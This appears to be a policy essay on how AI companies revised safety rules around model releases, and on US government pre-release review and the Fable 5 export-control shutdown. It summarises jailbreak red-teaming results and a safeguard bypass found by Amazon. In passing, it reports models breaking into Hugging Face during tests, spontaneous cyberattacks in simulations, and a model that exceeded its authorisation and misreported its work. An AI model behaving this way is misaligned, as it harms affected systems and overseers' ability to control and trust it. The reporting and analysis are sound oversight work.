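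Lifland was more impressed by a less noticed part of the announcement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make future models more capable. Using its model, the group estimates that if the company kept to this throughout a period of very rapid AI progress, an AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and one able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. The waiting period recurs with each new model, whereas the training delay happens once. These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself, but the comparison shows why a six-week delay at one company may not give society six more weeks to prepare.

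Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check either rule. They did not see the original November schedule and will not see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic meanwhile kept shipping its existing products on schedule.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He hopes that visible restraint by one company will encourage others to follow. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to recognise that point if Anthropic reaches it.

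## Releases that went ahead while the standard was changed or disputed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released models while a rule that might have held the models back was changing, in dispute or unmet. A company that loosens a rule shortly before a release may have learned something new about the risk, found that nobody could follow the rule as written, or wanted to keep up with a rival.

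These explanations predict somewhat different evidence. If a company changed its standard because it learned something, it should be able to name what it found, and some of its findings should lead to stricter rules. If the old rule was unworkable, it would have caused trouble whether or not a competitor was about to launch. If the reason was competition, the changes would mostly make release easier.

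### Months of testing become days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" in that title came from a current tester, who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

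OpenAI defended its approach, saying that automated tests struck a good balance, The Decoder reported. In its revised Preparedness Framework, dated April 15 and released within days of the newspaper's report, OpenAI gave a similar reason. It wrote that it could now release better models more often because advances in reasoning required less training than before, so it wanted tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment", with deeper checks from time to time.

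OpenAI gave the pace of releases as a reason for changing how it tested its models, which is good evidence that the pace affected its testing. It is weaker evidence that the tests got worse, because some testing can be done faster. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and 100 testers can work as many hours in a week as two can in a year. But other tests are hard to speed up. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, evaluators have to wait for the beginners to do the work.

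Before this revision, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune. The revision replaced that limit with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented as part of streamlining the old levels. OpenAI left open whether sufficiently minimizing a risk means bringing it down to medium, so it is unclear whether the new rule is looser. OpenAI published the system card for its o3 model in the same month as the revision.

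### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card's account of the safety tests "meager", while Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*.

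Part of the disagreement is about the word "release". Google called the model a preview and promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. If its promises applied only to generally available models, Google still had time to keep them. But calling the model a preview did not prevent anyone from misusing it in March.

In the April card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Google replaced that promise in the corresponding paragraph of its updated May 9 card with a sentence about updating model cards from time to time. It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public first got access.

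In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Google replied that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google may well have finished its tests before the launch and written them up afterwards, in which case the model could have met Google's standard on time. But outsiders had no model card to check this against for the first three weeks. The promise to publish one did not delay the launch. Google did not say that it had found a reason not to publish cards early, or that it could not have produced this one sooner, so neither reason explains why the card came late, though haste or disorganisation might.

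### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic changed the wording from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" and called this a minor revision.

How minor the change was depends on how many people it covered. The policy counted insiders as sophisticated if they had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. Outsiders did not know whether this group was a few engineers or a large share of the staff.

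It is also unclear whether the old wording would have stopped the release. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the protections as a precaution, taken before the company was sure that Opus 4 needed them. If the model did not need ASL-3, Anthropic might have been able to release it under the lower standard. But the company chose to announce that it met ASL-3, and the revised wording made it easier to do so truthfully.

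Anthropic's reason was that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were the more likely danger. This is consistent with the rule being unworkable, since it is very hard to protect a file from people whose jobs require them to work with it. That difficulty existed before May 2025, but Anthropic changed the standard when it was about to apply it to a model for the first time. A company may read its own rule closely only when it has to follow it, so the timing fits either an honest correction or a convenient one.

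Critics accused Anthropic of breaking another promise with the same release. In its 2023 policy, the company had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that it had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. However, Anthropic had updated its policy on March 31, seven weeks before reaching ASL-3, to clarify which abilities would require protections beyond that level. Anthropic kept its promise if defining a level means naming the abilities that trigger it, but the critics have a better case if it also means describing all the protections.

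### From "requires" to "remain free"

Anthropic made a larger change to its promise to pause. In its original policy, it wrote that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that requirement from the policy and left narrower commitments that depend on what competitors are doing. When it clarified the new policy on April 2, it wrote that "we remain free to take measures such as pausing".

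An Anthropic executive cited competition directly, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. The company argued that the rule was unworkable because pausing alone would leave less careful rivals in front. But the rule was unworkable only because of competition, so the evidence can't separate competition from unworkability as explanations, and they may be the same explanation. The evidence also doesn't show whether Anthropic was more worried about the world's safety or its own position, since a pause would have hurt both if the company's argument is right.

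The timing gives critics some support. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research. So it replaced the policy when it was close to having to apply that threshold's stricter requirements.

However, Anthropic does not appear to have rushed to release models after the rewrite. According to Amodei, it held Mythos back until June, and it later delayed a training run although no published rule required it to. The rewrite made a faster release possible, but Anthropic is not known to have released any model because of it.

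Anthropic made a smaller revision, to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, on May 26, 2026, about two weeks before Fable 5 came out. The company said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". That explanation does not show whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, but Anthropic also published a marked-up copy of the changes.

### Two readings of one clause

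On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for hacking. For such a model, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

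OpenAI had published its answer on the day of the release, in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

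Both sides can cite the framework's wording. The row on hacking mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the danger, but the column that lists what OpenAI must do doesn't make it a condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. AI Lab Watch's reading is more neutral, since it analysed the framework when it came out in 2025, long before the dispute over this model. It concluded that High hacking ability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards.

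OpenAI's reading also depended on long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. It had no robust test for this ability, so it relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. Elsewhere in the same card, it wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI's testers had watched the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours.

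OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that out, but it took the lack of good evidence on autonomy as enough reason to leave the extra safeguards off. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the clause would probably have applied on either reading. OpenAI also admitted that it did not have what the clause called for. Its monitoring of staff use reviewed activity only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

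The clause might not have delayed the public release, because it covers large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI might have complied by limiting how its own staff used the model while still selling it to customers. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

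Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that companies may change their plans under that law as long as they don't violate or lie about them. OpenAI could therefore have amended the clause before February 5. OpenAI says it had only recently noticed the problem, which would make the change a repair of a badly written rule. Nothing in the record contradicts this, but the change also removed an obligation OpenAI was not ready to meet.

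A separate question is what OpenAI counted as sufficient safeguards for customers. Its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in the system that screens hacking requests. They found six complete ones, about one every 229 hours, and 14 partial ones. Britain's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests that OpenAI had supplied.

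OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers found were "not blocking" and promised to fix them. Its main reasons for accepting the remaining risk were that new jailbreaks would be hard to find and that it could still detect and ban the people using them. Ten hours of searching is not much of an obstacle, although the Institute's testers are far more skilled than most attackers. The second reason is better, since a jailbreak that gets an attacker's account banned may be of little use in a long hacking campaign. OpenAI had never said how many universal jailbreaks, or how few hours of searching, would stop a release, so outsiders could not tell whether it had applied an existing standard or chosen one after seeing the results.

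### Astra and the duty to halt

The Preparedness Framework is stricter about Critical models. If a model reaches that level in hacking, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After the break-in at Hugging Face, several experts argued that the models responsible had already reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). One of those models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released as a High model.

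A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought the break-in met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute because the models might not have exploited the most serious kind of flaw. When Fortune asked whether the models had met the threshold, OpenAI did not answer and promised a technical report instead. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently had not given that label to the models that broke into Hugging Face.

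OpenAI moved faster with Astra but did not halt everything. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, explained that some Astra training and tests already met OpenAI's new security requirements and were continuing, while many others remained on hold. Whether this counts as halting development depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the safeguards for a Critical model. The framework had left them to be specified later, so OpenAI was writing the standard when it already had a model that would have to meet it. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026).

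Even so, this case differs from the earlier ones because most of the changes made OpenAI's work harder. The company reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also limited access to Astra's strongest hacking functions and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI could also identify what it had learned, which was that its monitoring before July had not covered every training run and test in which a model used tools. Learning from experience explains these changes better than competition does.

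The release of GPT-6 Astra is still open to dispute. On September 28, the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). In OpenAI's own test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Astra had behaved better than its predecessor. Both results can be accurate because the tests were different. But GPT-6 Astra would have failed if OpenAI had also required it to behave better than its predecessor on the Institute's test.

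### How much timing proves

Critics often point to how close a policy change was to a release. This is weaker evidence when a company revises its policy often, because some revisions will come shortly before a launch by coincidence. Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its policy about every five weeks. A release on a random day in that period would have had about a 42% chance of falling within two weeks after a revision. The change to the weapons threshold two weeks before Fable 5 is therefore not very suspicious.

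The insider change is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. Anthropic put only three new versions into effect in the 497 days between October 15, 2024 and the rewrite in February 2026. A randomly timed release would have fallen within eight days after one of them about 5% of the time. So the approaching launch of Opus 4 probably influenced the revision, but the calculation can't show whether Anthropic was fixing a flaw it had just noticed or removing an obstacle to the launch.

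The direction of Anthropic's revisions is slight further evidence that competition doesn't explain all of them. If it did, nearly all of them should make release easier, and they don't. For example, the version of April 29, 2026 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But giving up the duty to pause probably matters more than adding a reviewer, so counting the stricter and looser changes would be misleading.

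A record of who first complained about a rule, and when, would be the best evidence of whether a company changed it to fix a mistake or to meet a launch schedule. Anthropic's May 2025 correction would look overdue if its security staff had called the insider rule impossible in 2024, but it would look like a concession to the schedule if the first complaint came that month from someone responsible for the launch. The same question applies to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in its note about the model that it had "recently realized" the clause was ambiguous, but did not say whether it noticed before or after it classified the model as High.

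## What voluntary government review means in practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reinterpret or rewrite the rules in these cases because the rules were their own. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models. At the government's request, OpenAI had by the end of that month launched a new model to about 20 customers instead of the public.

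### The order step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the following procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability and choose the level at which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
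2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.
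5. Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that planned to give partners a model on March 31 could give the government access on March 1. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so public release might come in April or in July.

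A draft of the order had allowed the government 90 days. Trump abandoned that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware. A legal analysis on Mondaq called the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version. It described the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

The clause on licensing limits only what officials can do under Section 3. They keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thought officials had turned the review into a licence would need another law to sue under.

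### A framework few people have read

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported on August 4 that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the final version differed from the draft.

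Later that day the White House presented the framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

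Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one.

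During the 30 days, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment. Only some employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the government would help review it. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to what customers will get. But a company then learns about any problem late, when fixing it is most likely to delay the launch.

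The framework excludes open models such as gpt-oss, although nobody can recall their weights after release. An American company could therefore release the weights of a very capable model without this review.

According to Semafor, the White House told companies on August 4 that it would not publish the framework, though officials also said they would hold a public event to promote it. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to reconsider. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

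On November 4 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said a government task force would within a week or two set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list of existing laws would differ from the framework, and there was no sign by early December that the White House had published the framework.

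### CAISI's agreements and unpublished findings

Companies were already submitting models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before the order. CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

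The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST, the agency that houses it, only a consulting role. Some officials thought the order was assigning CAISI's existing work to a new group, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. In the same month, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Journal named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction. According to the Journal, CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

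In April the White House also removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job leading CAISI, Transformer reported. By August it had reportedly ousted his successor, Chris Fall, too. Members of both parties objected to the silence. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked for the specific reasons for the instruction and the dismissals.

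The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI chose which results to publish, and the administration could stop publication without breaking an agreement. A company can truthfully say that the government tested its model, but without CAISI's reports, customers can't tell whether the testers found anything wrong.

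### Three meanings of "voluntary"

Officials and companies both call government review voluntary, but the word can mean at least three things:

- No legal duty: a company that declines the review breaks no law.
- No penalty: officials won't treat a company worse because it declined.
- No pressure: officials don't push the company to agree, so it can decide on the merits.

An employee whose contract does not require weekend work has no legal duty to come in on Saturday. But she faces a penalty if her manager would pass her over for promotion for staying home. If the manager would never do that but phones her three times on Friday to ask, she is still under pressure. Her employer could describe the work as voluntary in each case.

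It is much harder to check whether a company would be penalized for refusing a review than whether the law requires it to take part. Anyone can read the law, but if every company agrees to be reviewed, nobody sees what would have happened to one that refused, even if companies agreed because they feared a penalty.

### GPT-5.6's 13 days

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first important test of voluntary review, although officials had not yet finished the framework. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the model's release, the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict an upcoming launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

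| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around late May | OpenAI begins showing GPT-5.6 to the government |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 24 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that the launch will be limited |
| June 26 | OpenAI opens a preview to about 20 companies |
| July 7 | OpenAI announces the date of the general release |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

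The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

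The model was ready for a wider release by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the most capable version, Sol, had not reached the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete, working one by itself. Officials never published the standard they applied instead. The limited launch is evidence that officials' idea of "safe enough" can restrict a release that a company's own definition allows.

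The government clearly affected who could use the model, but how long it delayed the general release is less certain. It may have added all 13 days of the preview or hardly any, as OpenAI had its own reasons for some of that time. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release and planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer.

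OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official responded to reports that the administration had given the company a "green light" by saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to companies. The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had waited for further CAISI tests and meetings with officials, and had kept technical experts in Washington to answer their questions.

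OpenAI did not refuse, so it is unknown whether it would have faced a penalty. The government's action against Anthropic earlier that month had shown that officials could take a model off the market, and OpenAI's executives would have had to consider that possibility. That action was not a punishment for refusing a review, since Anthropic had reportedly worked with officials before its launch. The legal analysis on Mondaq advised developers that participation might be close to a requirement in practice, because declining could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. A person familiar with the later framework talks said the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

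OpenAI was very likely under pressure. A cabinet secretary had warned its chief executive against proceeding, and the company accepted restrictions while publicly objecting to them. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It described the limited launch as a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

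OpenAI also described the government's role differently in public and to its staff. In public, it said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. If officials could reject a customer, they effectively had the power to license access, but if they could only comment on the names, OpenAI still chose its own customers.

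Altman was more positive on the day of the general release. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) quotes him describing a "collaborative back and forth". He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". This is some evidence that OpenAI found the review useful, though a company that expects to bring its next model to the same officials has a reason to be polite. Altman did not say what the many changes were, and they could have been important new safeguards or adjustments to the customer list.

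Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Critics cited in the same article worried that officials could favour one company over another without published criteria or a way to appeal. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed any restriction on access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported his warning that restrictions would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

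### De Mooy's five questions

The order would not have prevented a repeat of this. OpenAI's month of previews roughly fits the 30 days of government access, and the 13 days fit the period for trusted partners, which the order does not limit. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposes five questions for judging the framework. De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, but argues that developers, customers and members of Congress should be able to answer these questions.

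| Question | What is known | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A classified hacking test and a loose description | A public statement of the abilities that count and the evidence needed |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | A maximum, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Companies that the developer and the government choose together | Published criteria |
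| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No known procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | Very little | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

A published threshold would let a developer predict, before training ends, whether the government will want to review a model. Lawmakers have often used the amount of computation in training because it is easy to measure. An earlier federal rule used 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. It would fall below both thresholds but be just as dangerous. De Mooy would therefore use a computation threshold to decide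 which models to examine, and then test their abilities directly.

The time limit matters most for release dates. If a developer has to wait for an answer, officials can delay a launch by doing nothing, without giving a reason. If the developer can go ahead on day 31, officials must either finish on time or give a legal reason for stopping the release. The drawback is that a small team of testers might run out of time with a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service raised the related concern that the period might be too short to identify the risks. De Mooy's proposal partly addresses this by letting officials extend a restriction if they can name a law that allows it.

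The White House has said little about why it kept the framework private. An official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast something merely because it was unclassified. The case for keeping the hacking tests secret is stronger, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. De Mooy agrees that some technical details should stay classified.

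This argument does not apply to the rest of the framework. A foreign spy would gain nothing from knowing how many days a review can last or how a company can appeal. The government's export rules for encryption are a precedent. They listed the key lengths that made a product subject to control, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

The case for flexibility is stronger, because models change quickly and officials who can negotiate may get a safeguard repaired faster than a formal procedure would allow. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes a White House spokeswoman who called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. Michael said in November that without a framework the public could trust, Congress might write a law that would "kill the industry". But the public is unlikely to put much trust in a framework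 it cannot read. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected that the rules were both secret and voluntary. Flexibility also favors companies that already have good relations with officials over those that were not at the August meeting. A developer that has never seen the terms cannot make an informed choice about accepting them.

### What a review of hacking leaves out

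Under the order, a model's hacking ability alone determines whether it is a covered frontier model. Heron, the hypothetical model that could guide a biology graduate through growing a dangerous virus, would not be covered if it were poor at hacking. Its developer would still decide whether its classifiers were good enough.

The reported framework may be broader, because "national security risks" could include biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI also tests for. But officials have not said how dangerous a model would have to be in biology to count as a national security risk, and nobody has to act on CAISI's findings. Companies therefore still decide how much of these risks is acceptable, even when the government helps measure them.

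Alignment is further from the order's purpose. The Congressional Research Service described the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its authorisation and reported poorly on its work. A test of hacking ability would not have revealed either fault, and it would not show whether a model was unusually good at manipulating people.

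Even for hacking, a review before release covers only part of the danger. Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, Sol was among the models that began breaking into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. CAISI had already tested Sol, but the break-in resulted from how OpenAI ran its research. The framework's rules on secure storage and access logs might reduce this risk during the 30 days, but they would not cover the months of training and testing before the government gets access.

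The August version of the framework also had no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes a real incident, according to Axios, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The White House accord, a separate voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, does cover alignment. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, but those standards will also be internal.

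## The Fable 5 suspension: when the government rejected a company's judgment

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market by imposing export controls on them. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier and had judged Fable 5 safe enough for anyone to use. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

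### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic removed the hacking safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it only to vetted organisations, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was therefore supposed to give no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 was far better than both at skills such as developing exploits.

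The planned release date affected these safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers could not yet separate dangerous biology from harmless biology precisely enough, so the company blocked most of the subject rather than wait for better safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The safeguards were therefore stricter than Anthropic thought ideal, although critics usually worry that a company in a hurry will loosen them.

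Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaking Fable 5 slow and expensive enough that it could detect attackers and stop them before they did much damage, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help with this. It did not promise that nobody would jailbreak the model. Outside researchers, who could earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal one, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic did not say whether testers had found partial jailbreaks.

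### From launch to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the planned launch several times and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear that they would treat the launch as the first test case for the new executive order.

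Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

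The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat. Both sides may be describing the same calls. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and officials who wanted the model withdrawn immediately could have taken that as a refusal.

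At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m., although Commerce had officially restricted only foreigners' access.

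### Minor, narrow or universal

Much of the dispute was about how much the bypass had unlocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three grades of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak produces an answer that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution, so it can succeed without unlocking anything dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

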